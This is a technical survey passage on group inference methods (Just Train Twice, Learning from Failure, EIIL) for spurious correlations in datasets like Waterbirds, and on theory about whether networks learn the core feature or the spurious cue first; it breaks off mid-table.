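# Datasets where the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious cue

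## How early errors are used to find hidden groups

A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs, such as photographs, into classes from training examples labeled with the right answer. In almost any training set, more than one property of the input is correlated with the label. The *core feature* is the property that the classifier's builders want it to use, and its relation to the label still holds at test time, when the classifier is run on new data. A *spurious cue* is a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be at test time. Researchers also call the core feature an "invariant feature" and the cue a "bias attribute" or "shortcut". A classifier that relies on the cue looks accurate on data like its training set but fails on inputs where the cue doesn't match the label.

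Good remedies exist when the spurious cue has been recorded for every training example, but it usually hasn't been. *Group inference* methods therefore try to guess which training examples go against the cue. Most of them use the mistakes that a network makes early in training. The reasoning is that the network learns the cue first, so the examples it still gets wrong are the ones where the cue points to the wrong answer. If the network learns the core feature first, this reasoning fails and the mistakes mark something else.

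### Waterbirds

The usual illustration is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it from two older image collections in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of the original photographs and pasted each one onto a new scene. The water scenes show ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious cue.

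In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 percent of the landbirds against land. The share of training examples on which the cue agrees with the label, here 95 percent, is the *correlation strength*. Examples on which the two agree are *majority* examples and the others are *minority* examples; some papers call them "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting". Only about 23 percent of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds. Landbirds on land make up about 73 percent of the set, waterbirds on water 22 percent, landbirds on water 4 percent and waterbirds on land 1 percent, or 56 images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

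Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output for input $x_i$ fits the label $y_i$. Every example counts the same, so 56 images out of 4,795 have little effect on the sum. The standard measure of the harm this causes is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any group, where groups are defined by label and cue. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, by ERM until it converged. On the test images, it reached 97.3 percent average accuracy (with the groups weighted by their training shares) and 60.0 percent on the worst group.

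The converged network's training accuracy does not reveal this, because the network classifies every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network stopped after one epoch, or one pass through the data, classified 86.2 percent of the training images correctly but only 7.1 percent of the worst group, or 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land. With a strong penalty on large weights, which also keeps a network from fitting every image, the figure for that group was 35.7 percent, or 20 of the 56.

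When all the training images have group labels, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) can minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Together with early stopping, it raised worst-group test accuracy to 86.0 percent. But someone has to know beforehand that backgrounds matter and then label thousands of them. The three methods below are meant to get most of that gain without the labels.

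### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, made a very simple procedure out of early mistakes:

1. Train an *identification model* by ERM for only $T$ epochs.
2. Collect the *error set* $E$, which is every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each member of $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model on the new set, again by ERM.

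The final model thus minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is $\lambda$ if example $i$ is in the error set and 1 if it is not. With $\lambda=1$ the method is plain ERM again. The delicate quantity is $T$. If it is too large, the identification model fits everything and the error set is empty. If it is too small, the model has not yet learned the cue, and its errors say little about who is in the minority. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of small networks, makes the same point: the initial phase in which the network acquires the cue sets a minimum time before anyone should save the identification model. On Waterbirds the final accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 and fell off on both sides. Liu and colleagues settled on $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$. Sixty epochs is less training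 than it sounds, since they used a learning rate one hundredth of the one for their ERM baseline, plus a heavy weight penalty.

The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for ERM and 91.4 percent for group DRO. (This ERM figure is higher than the 60.0 percent above because Liu and colleagues chose ERM's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy.) The method still needs some group labels, because the user chooses $T$ and $\lambda$ by measuring worst-group accuracy on a smaller validation set with known groups. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5 percent.

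They also opened the error set and compared it with the true groups. It contained 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1 percent of it. For each group they reported an enrichment, meaning how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training data. Multiplying these figures out gives an error set of roughly 257 images:

| Group | Share of training set | Enrichment | Approximate number in error set |
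|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 1% | 15.92 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 4% | 6.97 | 68 |
| Waterbirds on water (majority) | 22% | 2.40 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land (majority) | 73% | 0.02 | 4 |

So even on the benchmark that best fits the theory, more than half of the error set consists of majority examples, nearly all of them waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect label imbalance, because waterbirds are the rarer class and an undertrained model misclassifies them on any background. Including these images helped, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 percent without them. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than one point. The error set therefore needs the right mix of groups, but which particular images it contains matters little.

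### Learning from Failure

A year earlier, *Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had trained two networks side by side. The biased network $f_B$ serves as the identification model, and the user keeps the debiased network $f_D$. At every step, the algorithm draws a small batch of examples, updates $f_B$ with a loss that favours easy examples, and updates $f_D$ with a loss that gives more weight to examples that are hard for $f_B$.

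The loss for $f_B$ is generalized cross-entropy (GCE). If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, then

$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

Ordinary cross-entropy (CE) is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is $-\frac{1}{p_y}\nabla p_y$. Differentiating GCE gives $-p_y^{\,q-1}\nabla p_y$, so the two gradients differ by one factor:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{GCE}=p_y^{\,q}\;\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}$$

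As $q$ goes to 0, the factor goes to 1 and GCE turns into cross-entropy. At $q=1$, GCE becomes $1-p_y$, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. In between, $q$ sets how strongly training discounts examples that the network does not yet fit. LfF uses $q=0.7$. At that value, an example keeps 93 percent of its cross-entropy gradient if the network already gives the right label a probability of 0.9, 20 percent if the probability is 0.1, and 4 percent if it is 0.01. Training therefore reinforces whatever the network learns first, and examples that do not fit it stay unlearned for longer.

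The debiased network trains on cross-entropy, with each example multiplied by a relative-difficulty weight:

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

Suppose $f_D$ still gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69. If $f_B$ gives the right label a probability of 0.99 for a waterbird on water, its loss is 0.01 and the example's weight is about 0.01. If $f_B$ gives the right label a probability of only 0.05 for a waterbird on land, its loss is 3.0 and the weight is 0.81. Nam and colleagues compute the weights from moving averages of the losses because the losses fluctuate from step to step.

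In an experiment by Nam and colleagues on coloured handwritten digits, LfF improved accuracy when its biased network was trained with GCE, but not with cross-entropy. The label was the digit, and colour agreed with it on 99 percent of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. Ordinary training reached 50.3 percent accuracy, LfF with GCE 74.0 percent, and LfF with cross-entropy 49.9 percent. Their explanation is that a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy also learns part of the digit's shape, so its errors no longer single out the minority.

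*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) designed GCE for *label noise*, meaning examples whose recorded label disagrees with what the core feature indicates. The factor $p_y^{\,q}$ reduces the influence of such examples on training. LfF uses the same factor to keep $f_B$ from learning minority examples. But the factor depends only on how badly the network fits an example, and a wrong label can cause a bad fit just as a misleading background can. An image with a wrong label therefore also tends to get a high loss under $f_B$ and a large weight for $f_D$, which then trains heavily on the wrong label.

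### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL), came to the problem from another direction. In invariant learning, the training data come in several *environments*, such as images from different hospitals, and the learner looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the model's internal summary of an input. For two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$, the requirement is

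$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every value } h$$

In words: when the model's summary of two images is the same, the expected label must be the same too, whichever environment each image comes from. Invariant learners need to know the environments. EIIL makes them up, by looking for the division of the training data that breaks this requirement as badly as possible for a given model:

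1. Take a *reference model*, usually one trained by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to violate invariance as much as possible for the frozen model.
3. Fix the resulting split and train a new model on it with an invariant learner or with group DRO.

Step 2 needs a quantity that a computer can maximize. EIIL borrows one from invariant risk minimization (IRM), an earlier invariant-learning method. Multiply the reference model's output by a number $w$ that equals 1, and ask how steeply the loss within an environment would change if $w$ moved. If the model suits the environment, rescaling its output gains nothing and the slope is zero. The objective is the size of that slope,

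$$\big\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\tilde R^{e}(w\circ\Phi,\mathbf q)\big\rVert,\qquad \tilde R^{e}(\Phi,\mathbf q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i)$$

where $q_i(e)$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$. In the pseudocode, the objective adds up the slopes of the two environments, and a random draw from the final probabilities settles where each example goes.

For a reference model that uses only the spurious cue, the worst possible split is the one into majority and minority, as Creager and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. For example, if the model looks only at the background, this split puts all images whose bird and background match into one environment and the rest into the other. Among the images with water, the first environment then contains only waterbirds and the second only landbirds. The model's summary is the same for all of these images,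 but the expected label goes from one extreme to the other between the two environments.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3 percent with ERM, 78.7 percent with EIIL followed by group DRO, and 84.6 percent with group DRO using the true groups. EIIL placed most of the minority images in the same inferred environment, though the separation was imperfect.

The link to early errors is clearer in a faster version of the method, which sorts examples into bins by the reference model's confidence and then separates the two labels within each bin. When the reference model is very confident, this roughly separates its errors from its correct answers. On CivilComments, a large set of online comments with toxicity labels, the two environments matched the reference model's errors and non-errors. EIIL and Just Train Twice therefore start with the same kind of split on that dataset but use it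 differently.

### The assumption they share

All three methods need a first model that relies on the spurious cue. Just Train Twice builds on the observation that simple ERM models "tend to fit groups with easy-to-learn spurious correlations". Nam and colleagues say their results depend on knowing that "the bias attribute is learned earlier than the target attribute". They consider this "yes/no type of knowledge" a small thing to ask of a user compared with labelling the cue on every image. Creager and colleagues write that their split requires knowing either the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it. On Waterbirds, they got better environments from reference models that had not finished training, and they suspect this is because "ERM focuses on the easy-to-compute features like background ...".

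None of this explains why models should learn the spurious cue first. Liu and colleagues list as an open question why early-stopped models "seem to consistently latch onto the spurious correlations in our datasets". That observation covers only their datasets. Researchers had chosen Waterbirds and its companions because ordinary training does badly on them, so these datasets could hardly show how often models learn the core feature first.

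The assumption has direct support for Waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracked a network's predictions for landbirds against land, the largest group, over the course of training, and separated the background's contribution to the output from the bird's. The background's contribution converged much faster. A dataset and model together are *shortcut-first* if the model learns the spurious cue earlier in training, as here, and *core-first* if it learns the core feature earlier. Nam and colleagues had already distinguished harmful cues, which they called malignant, from the others, which they called benign.

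Even when models learn the spurious cue first, these methods need a first model that relies on it to the right degree. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods as different ways of limiting the first model so that it "relies only on the spurious correlations". Just Train Twice and EIIL limit the number of epochs, and LfF changes the loss. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that such methods peak at 79 percent worst-group accuracy if the first model stops training at exactly the right moment, and reach 68 percent without early stopping. To find that moment, the user needs validation images with group labels, and therefore has to know the cue already.

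*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) notes that existing signals for finding minority examples come, "with few exceptions", from early training. It proposes a signal from a finished model, which is whether the model's prediction changes when a training image is altered in a fixed way. Retraining with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, compared with 85.8 percent when the true groups were used.

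### An example with counts

A training set of 1,000 images, half waterbirds and half landbirds, with a correlation strength of 95 percent has 475 waterbirds on water, 25 waterbirds on land, 475 landbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. An early model that follows the background predicts "waterbird" for the 500 images with water and "landbird" for the other 500. It gets 950 right, and its 50 errors are exactly the minority examples, the 25 waterbirds on land and the 25 landbirds on water. Just Train Twice would repeat these 50 images, and at $\lambda=19$ they would balance the other 950. LfF would give them weights near 1 and the rest weights near 0, and EIIL would put them in a separate environment.

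Now suppose the early model relies mainly on the bird. It recognizes a landbird on water as readily as a landbird on land, so there is no particular reason to expect minority examples among its errors. The error set can then include mislabelled examples, where the model classifies the bird correctly but the label is wrong, and difficult examples, where the bird is tiny, half hidden or of an unusual species. It can still include some minority examples, either because they are mislabelled or difficult or because the model also makes some use of the background.

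Suppose 20 of the 1,000 images have wrong labels and another 40 are too difficult for the early model. Suppose also that 95 percent of each kind are majority examples, like the rest of the data. (For wrong labels, this is expected in a dataset like Waterbirds, whose makers chose each background to match the recorded label.) The error set then has 60 images, 57 from the majority and 3 from the minority. That is 5 percent minority, no better than picking images at random. Repeating them 19 times would leave the correlation strength at 95 percent and raise the share of wrong labels from 2 percent to 18 percent. A user without group labels would have little sign of the problem, since an error set of 60 looks much like one of 50. Wrong labels occur in Waterbirds itself, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results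 on "Corrected Waterbirds", a version with the labelling mistakes fixed.

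## Theory: what decides which feature a network learns first

Mislabelled and difficult images fill the error set only if the network learns the bird before the background. Several theoretical papers derive which of two features a network learns first, for networks simple enough to analyze. Most of them try to explain why networks learn spurious cues first, so they assume the cue is easier than the core feature. Some of their formulas also cover the case where the core feature is easier. In these formulas, how fast a network learns the cue depends on how easy the cue is and how often it agrees with the label.

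In this section, $\lambda$ stands for the correlation strength. (Just Train Twice uses the same letter for its number of repeats.)

### What makes a feature easy

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, point out that researchers often treat "spurious" and "easy" as synonyms but mean very different things by "easy". At least five meanings are in use:

- Signal strength is the size of the feature in the input. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, treat an image as a set of patches. One patch holds the core feature multiplied by a number $\beta_c$, another holds the cue multiplied by $\beta_s$, and the larger number marks the easier feature.
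- Noise level is how much the feature varies compared with its size. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, define a noise-to-signal ratio $R=\sigma/\lVert v\rVert$, where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the feature's size and $\sigma$ its noise. A lower ratio means an easier feature.
- The number of linear pieces is how many straight segments a boundary needs to separate the classes perfectly with that feature alone.
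- Degree applies to features built from entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. It is the number of entries that one has to multiply together.
- Learning time is how long gradient descent takes to learn the feature.

These definitions can rank the same two features differently. Suppose the core feature has size 3 and noise 3, and the cue has size 1 and noise 0.05. The core feature is stronger, but the cue has the lower noise-to-signal ratio, 0.05 against 1. In the two-layer network that Yang and colleagues analyze, both rankings matter, at different times. At first, each feature's contribution to the output grows with the square of its size, so the core feature leads by nine to one if the correlation is nearly perfect. Later, when the network has found the best linear fit, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt2\,R_s/R_c$ to the output for a majority example. Here that is 0.07, on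 a scale where the label is 1. An identification model saved at the first point would rely on the core feature, and one saved at the second point would rely on the cue. (The numbers are only an illustration of the two formulas.)

Degree and the number of pieces also don't always predict how hard a function is to learn. A *parity* is the product of several $\pm1$ entries, so its value depends on whether the number of $-1$ entries is even or odd. Qiu and colleagues show that $k+1$ simple units are enough to compute a parity of $k$ entries. The size of the solution therefore grows only linearly with $k$, but the time needed to learn it grows exponentially. A *staircase function* such as $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has the same degree as the parity of its three entries, but a network can learn it one term at a time, and the learning time grows only polynomially with the degree. Neither function contains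 any noise, so both would be equally easy under a definition based on noise.

Learning time is the definition that matters for early errors, and Qiu and colleagues use it. But measuring it requires training a network, and the result may differ between networks. The other definitions are useful to the extent that they predict learning time from the data.

### Two parities in competition

Each input in Qiu and colleagues' dataset is a string of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The product of $c$ of these entries is the core feature and always equals the label $y$. The product of $s$ other entries is the cue and equals the label with probability $\lambda$. The remaining entries are irrelevant.

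The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network initially outputs zero for every string, so the first gradient step changes the weight between a unit and entry $x_j$ in proportion to the average of $y\,x_j$ over the strings that activate the unit.

To see how the cue enters this average, compare the training data with uniformly random strings. Strings on which the two products agree are $2\lambda$ times as common in the training data, and strings on which they disagree are $2(1-\lambda)$ times as common. If $\chi_c$ and $\chi_s$ are the two products, the expression $1+(2\lambda-1)\chi_c\chi_s$ gives the right factor in both cases. Since $y=\chi_c$ and $\chi_c^2=1$, it follows that for any function $g$ of the input

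$$\mathbb E_\lambda[\,y\,g(x)\,]=\mathbb E[\,\chi_c\,g(x)\,]+(2\lambda-1)\,\mathbb E[\,\chi_s\,g(x)\,]$$

where $\mathbb E_\lambda$ averages over the training data and $\mathbb E$ over uniformly random strings. So the first step on the biased data is the same as a step on unbiased data whose label consists of the whole core feature plus a fraction $2\lambda-1$ of the cue. At $\lambda=0.9$ the fraction is 0.8.

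Now take a unit whose weights all start at 1. It is active when most entries are $+1$. What matters is therefore the correlation between the majority vote of all $n$ entries and the product of some $k$ of them, which Qiu and colleagues call $\xi_k$. If $x_j$ belongs to the core feature, multiplying $\chi_c$ by $x_j$ removes a factor and leaves a product of $c-1$ entries. If it does not, the product grows to $c+1$ entries. The same goes for the cue. After subtracting the gradient of an irrelevant entry, Qiu and colleagues obtain these gaps, up to a sign:

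$$\text{cue: }\left(\lambda-\tfrac12\right)(\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1})\qquad\qquad\text{core: }\tfrac12\,(\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1})$$

Only the sizes of the gaps matter here, because the network also contains units with the opposite sign.

If both features have the same degree, the two brackets are equal and the core feature has the larger gradient. At $\lambda=0.9$, the brackets are multiplied by 0.5 for the core feature and 0.4 for the cue. These factors are equal only at $\lambda=1$, where the two features are indistinguishable in the training data.

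The size of $\xi_k$ falls by a factor of order $n$ each time $k$ rises by two, so a feature whose degree is lower by two has a gradient gap about $n$ times as large. For strings of 101 entries, the exact coefficients make the bracket for degree 2 about 97 times as large as the bracket for degree 4. At $\lambda=0.9$, the gradient gap for a cue of degree 2 is therefore 78 times the gap for a core feature of degree 4, and the cue's gap is larger at any correlation strength above about 0.505. If the degrees are swapped, the core feature's gap is 121 times the cue's at $\lambda=0.9$ and is larger at every correlation strength. In this model, the degrees almost always determine which feature is learned first, and the correlation strength has little influence unless it is close to one half.

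Qiu and colleagues prove the gradient formula for even degrees. They also show that a network trained one layer at a time learns the cue when $c$ is much larger than $s$. They do not analyze ordinary training from start to finish. The claim that the network learns the core feature first when its degree is equal or lower is an inference from the formula, whose derivation works whichever feature has the higher degree. The inference is weak at equal degree, where a ratio of 0.5 to 0.4 suggests that the network learns both features at about the same time, much as it does in the study's staircase experiments.

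### Strength multiplied by correlation

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* presents a model of infinitely wide networks in which the ease of learning a feature can take any value. In this limit, a fixed function $K(x,x')$, the neural tangent kernel, gives how much a training step on example $x'$ changes the output for example $x$.

The model adds two simplifications. One part of the network handles the core feature and another part the cue, with no weights in common. And each part's kernel depends only on whether two examples have the same value of its feature:

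$$K_c(x_j,x_i)=\beta^c\,y_jy_i\qquad\qquad K_s(x_j,x_i)=\beta^s\,a_ja_i$$

Here $y$ is the label and $a$ is the cue's value; each is either $+1$ or $-1$. The strengths $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ are unknown positive numbers, and the paper deliberately does not specify what determines them.

At the start the expected output is zero, and each example pulls the output towards its own label with a force of one half. Adding up these pulls gives the initial speed of each part's output for example $j$:

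$$\text{core: }\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\beta^c\,y_jy_i\,y_i=\frac{\beta^c}{2}\,y_j\qquad\qquad\text{cue: }\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\beta^s\,a_ja_i\,y_i=\frac{\beta^s(2\lambda-1)}{2}\,a_j$$

In the first sum, every $y_i^2$ equals 1, so all examples pull the same way. In the second, each majority example contributes $+1$ and each minority example $-1$, which leaves $(2\lambda-1)n$. The network therefore learns the cue faster if and only if

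$$\beta^s(2\lambda-1)>\beta^c$$

Waterbirds has a correlation strength of 0.95, so the factor $2\lambda-1$ is 0.9, and the cue must be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to grow faster than it. If the two are equally strong, the core feature grows at a rate of $0.5\beta$ and the cue at $0.45\beta$.

The model also predicts which examples the network gets wrong. The network learns the core feature at speed $R_c=\beta^c/2$ and the cue at speed $R_s=\beta^s(2\lambda-1)/2$. The margin, the output multiplied by the label, is positive when the network is right. Its initial growth rate is $R_c+R_s$ for majority examples and $R_c-R_s$ for minority examples. The paper proves that if the cue is learned faster, then during an initial period the loss at the expected margin is below $\log 2$ for every majority example and above $\log 2$ for every minority example. A loss of $\log 2$ corresponds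 to a 50/50 prediction, so the errors are exactly the minority examples. Just Train Twice relies on this behavior.

The paper states that theorem only for a faster cue, but the reverse case follows from one line of algebra. If $R_c>R_s$, the majority and minority margins both start to grow in the right direction, and in expectation the network makes no errors. The minority's margin still grows more slowly, by a factor of 19 with equal strengths and $\lambda=0.95$. In this idealized case, a method that ranks examples by loss could therefore still find the minority, but a method that relies on misclassified examples would not.

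When an example is mislabelled but its cue matches the recorded label, as in a mislabelled Waterbirds image, the cue raises the margin on that label and the core feature lowers it. If such examples are too rare to alter the two speeds, their margin grows at $R_s-R_c$, the negative of the minority's rate. The early errors are therefore the minority examples if the cue is learned faster, and these mislabelled examples if the core feature is. This too is an inference from the model, which has no label noise.

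### The theorems in which the cue comes first

Deng and colleagues analyze a two-layer convolutional network whose units cube their input. The overlap $x_t$ between a unit and a feature then grows according to

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta A\,x_t^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Up to common factors, $A$ is at least $\beta_s^3(2\lambda-1)$ for the cue and at most $\beta_c^3$ for the core feature. Growth in proportion to the square turns a small lead into a very large one. If two features start level and one has an $A$ of 90 percent of the other's, the slower one has grown only about tenfold by the time the faster one shoots up. In the kernel model, the same difference in speed gives the faster feature a lead of about 11 percent early in training. Two models can thus agree on the order and disagree on whether there is a period in which the network knows only one feature, which is what the identification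 model needs.

Their theorem assumes that $\beta_c$ is much smaller than $\beta_s$. Under this assumption, the network learns the cue while its overlap with the core feature stays close to its random starting value, so worst-group accuracy is zero. In the discussion that follows, they weaken the requirement to $\beta_c^3<\beta_s^3(2\lambda-1)$. They also state the converse, that if $\beta_c>\beta_s$, the network learns the core feature rapidly, even with a large majority. They argue for this by exchanging the bounds on the two growth rates, without a separate theorem, and support it with a simulation. With $\lambda=0.98$ and a weaker core feature, ordinary training reached 97.7 percent accuracy overall and 0 percent on the worst group. With the same $\lambda$ and a stronger core feature, the network learned the core feature correctly.

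Yang and colleagues study a fully connected two-layer network trained on squared error. They use an earlier result that such a network behaves almost like a linear model during its first steps. In that period, the cue's contribution grows with its squared size multiplied by the difference between the number of examples that have it in one class and in the other. For two classes of equal size with the same correlation strength, the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's is

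$$\frac{(2\lambda-1)\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}$$

The factor $2\lambda-1$ appears in all these models, but the exponent on strength differs. The table shows how many times stronger than the core feature the cue must be before the formulas predict that the network learns it first. For Deng and colleagues, this is a sufficient condition, and their bounds don't determine which feature is learned first when the ratio is between 1 and the number shown.

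| Correlation strength | Kernel model (strength) | Yang and colleagues (size) | Deng and colleagues (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

At the correlation strengths of the usual benchmarks, a network learns the stronger feature first, and even a nearly perfect correlation between the spurious cue and the label cannot make it learn a weaker cue first. When that correlation is lower, the network can learn the core feature first even if it is somewhat weaker than the cue.

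Yang and colleagues also prove that early outputs separate the majority from the minority within a class, provided the majority is large enough relative to the minority and the noise. The core feature's size does not affect the gap between the two groups, because it shifts all examples in a class equally, but it does affect the noise term, so a strong core feature that varies a lot can hide the gap. Their method, SPARE, therefore clusters the outputs within each class and does not need the minority examples to be misclassified. Their theorem for the later stage, when the output depends almost entirely on the cue, has stricter conditions. The classes must be balanced, the minority must be a vanishing share of the data, and the cue's noise-to-signal ratio must be far below both 1 and the core feature's ratio.

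*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* tracks a two-layer ReLU network through ordinary training until well after it learns the cue. The label is the product of two input entries (up to a sign) and the cue is a single entry, so the cue is easier to learn by design. In the first phase, the network's weights on both features grow by similar percentages per step. Each step also adds a fixed amount, which is smaller for the core feature by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of the input. In the second phase, which takes up most of training, the network already classifies the majority examples with high confidence, so they contribute little gradient, and the growing weight on the cue now suppresses the core feature.

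The theorem shows that accuracy tends to 100 percent on the majority and to zero on the minority as $d$ grows. It requires small initial weights, large batches and a minority share that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. Only the second phase needs the last condition. If the minority share stays fixed, the network still learns the cue first, but the proof that it keeps ignoring the core feature no longer holds. In simulations with $d=100$ and a large enough minority, several units learned the core feature around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, though it never entirely forgot the cue. The paper does not analyze the case where the core feature is simpler than the cue.

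### How a learned cue slows the core feature

Once a feature is ahead, it also tends to stay ahead. Qiu and colleagues calculate what happens to the core feature once one part of the network has learned the cue as well as possible and the rest still contributes almost nothing. The best prediction from the cue alone gives probability $\lambda$ to the label the cue suggests.

Take 1,000 images with a correlation strength of 95 percent. Each of the 950 majority images now has a remaining error of 0.05, and each of the 50 minority images has one of 0.95. Both groups therefore pull with a total force of 47.5. With respect to the cue they pull in opposite directions and cancel out, which is why the cue stops growing. With respect to the core feature they pull in the same direction, with a combined force of 95. Before training, every image had an error of 0.5, for a total of 500. The core feature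 now learns at 95/500, or 19 percent, of its original speed. In general the factor is

$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2}=4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

It equals 0.75 at a correlation strength of 0.75, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99. A strong correlation therefore makes the network rely on the cue alone for longer, which gives users of Just Train Twice more time to save the identification model. In numerical calculations by Qiu and colleagues, the slowdown eases as the network becomes more confident about the core feature.

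The XOR paper reaches a related formula by a different route. In an idealized version with a single unit, the core feature catches up at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

This is 0.28 at a correlation strength of 0.95 and 0.09 at 0.99, so the core feature takes about three times as long to overtake the cue at 0.99.

The calculation of Qiu and colleagues also implies that an early lead for the core feature can slow the learning of the cue, although they do not work out this case. Suppose the network has learned the core feature first, 2 percent of the labels are wrong, and the cue agrees with the recorded label equally often whether that label is right or wrong. The network then learns the cue at $4\times0.98\times0.02$, or 8 percent, of the original speed. Half of the remaining pull toward the cue comes from the mislabelled images. Without wrong labels, the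 pull would fade to nothing as the network became certain of its answers.

### Noise and the final solution

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) examines which feature a network ends up using, not which one it learns first. In its model, the label is the core signal plus noise of variance $\eta_{core}^2$, and the cue is a copy of the label plus noise of variance $\eta_{spu}^2$, so the noise measures how imperfectly each feature matches the label. A two-layer linear network predicts the label as a number.

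The best predictor treats the features as two imperfect measurements of the same quantity and gives more weight to the more precise one. If the core feature gets a share $w$ of the weight and the cue the rest, the squared error is $w^2\eta_{core}^2+(1-w)^2\eta_{spu}^2$, which is smallest at

$$w=\frac{\eta_{spu}^2}{\eta_{core}^2+\eta_{spu}^2}$$

With equal noise each feature gets half the weight. If the core feature has half the cue's standard deviation, it gets 80 percent.

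Ye and colleagues put the noise of Waterbirds at 0 percent for the bird and 5 percent for the background. By their formula, the best predictor ignores the background completely. Yet when researchers tracked a network's training on Waterbirds, it learned the background first. The formula describes the solution that training eventually approaches, and a network can rely on the spurious cue for a long time before it gets there.

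A network could also learn an easy core feature first and later shift weight to a less noisy spurious cue, because wrong labels count as noise in the core feature here. A model can therefore fail on minority examples even if it learns the core feature first.

Ye and colleagues prove bounds on the error that remains after a common repair, which refits only the trained network's last layer on data without the spurious correlation. If the core noise is lower than the cue noise, the error after refitting approaches at most $1+\eta_{core}^2/\eta_{spu}^2$ times the best possible error. If the core noise is higher, the error stays above the best possible level, and their lower bound rises with the ratio of the two noise levels.

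### How far the models reach

All of these networks have two layers or behave like linear models, and their features are separate by construction, occupying different entries, patches, directions or parts of the network. But in a photograph, the bird and the background pass through the same early layers, and learning to detect an edge or a color for one may help with the other. Most of the results on learning order also cover only the first part of training.

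Within those limits, the models show that core-first datasets can exist, even when the spurious correlation is strong. The network learns the cue first only if the cue is both well correlated with the label and easy enough to learn. But the theory takes the feature strengths as inputs, and nobody can determine $\beta^s/\beta^c$ for backgrounds and birds just by looking at Waterbirds. Applying the condition to real data therefore requires a measurement on a trained network, such as prediction depth, the layer at which the network's answer for an example settles.

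## Theory: why training data alone cannot show which feature is the core one

Measurements on a trained network can show whether it learns the bird or the background first, but not which of the two is the core feature. The learning order depends only on the training images, their labels and the network. Two problems can have the same training data even though the core feature of one is the spurious cue of the other. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) built such a pair in *ZIN* and proved that every dataset with a spurious cue has such a counterpart.

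### One table, two processes

The example has a label and two features, and each of the three is either 0 or 1. In the image version, every picture shows a coloured handwritten digit. The first feature is the digit's shape, the second is its colour, and the two labels are equally common. The training data contain four kinds of examples:

| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Share of examples | If shape is the core feature | If colour is the core feature |
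|---|---|---|---|---|
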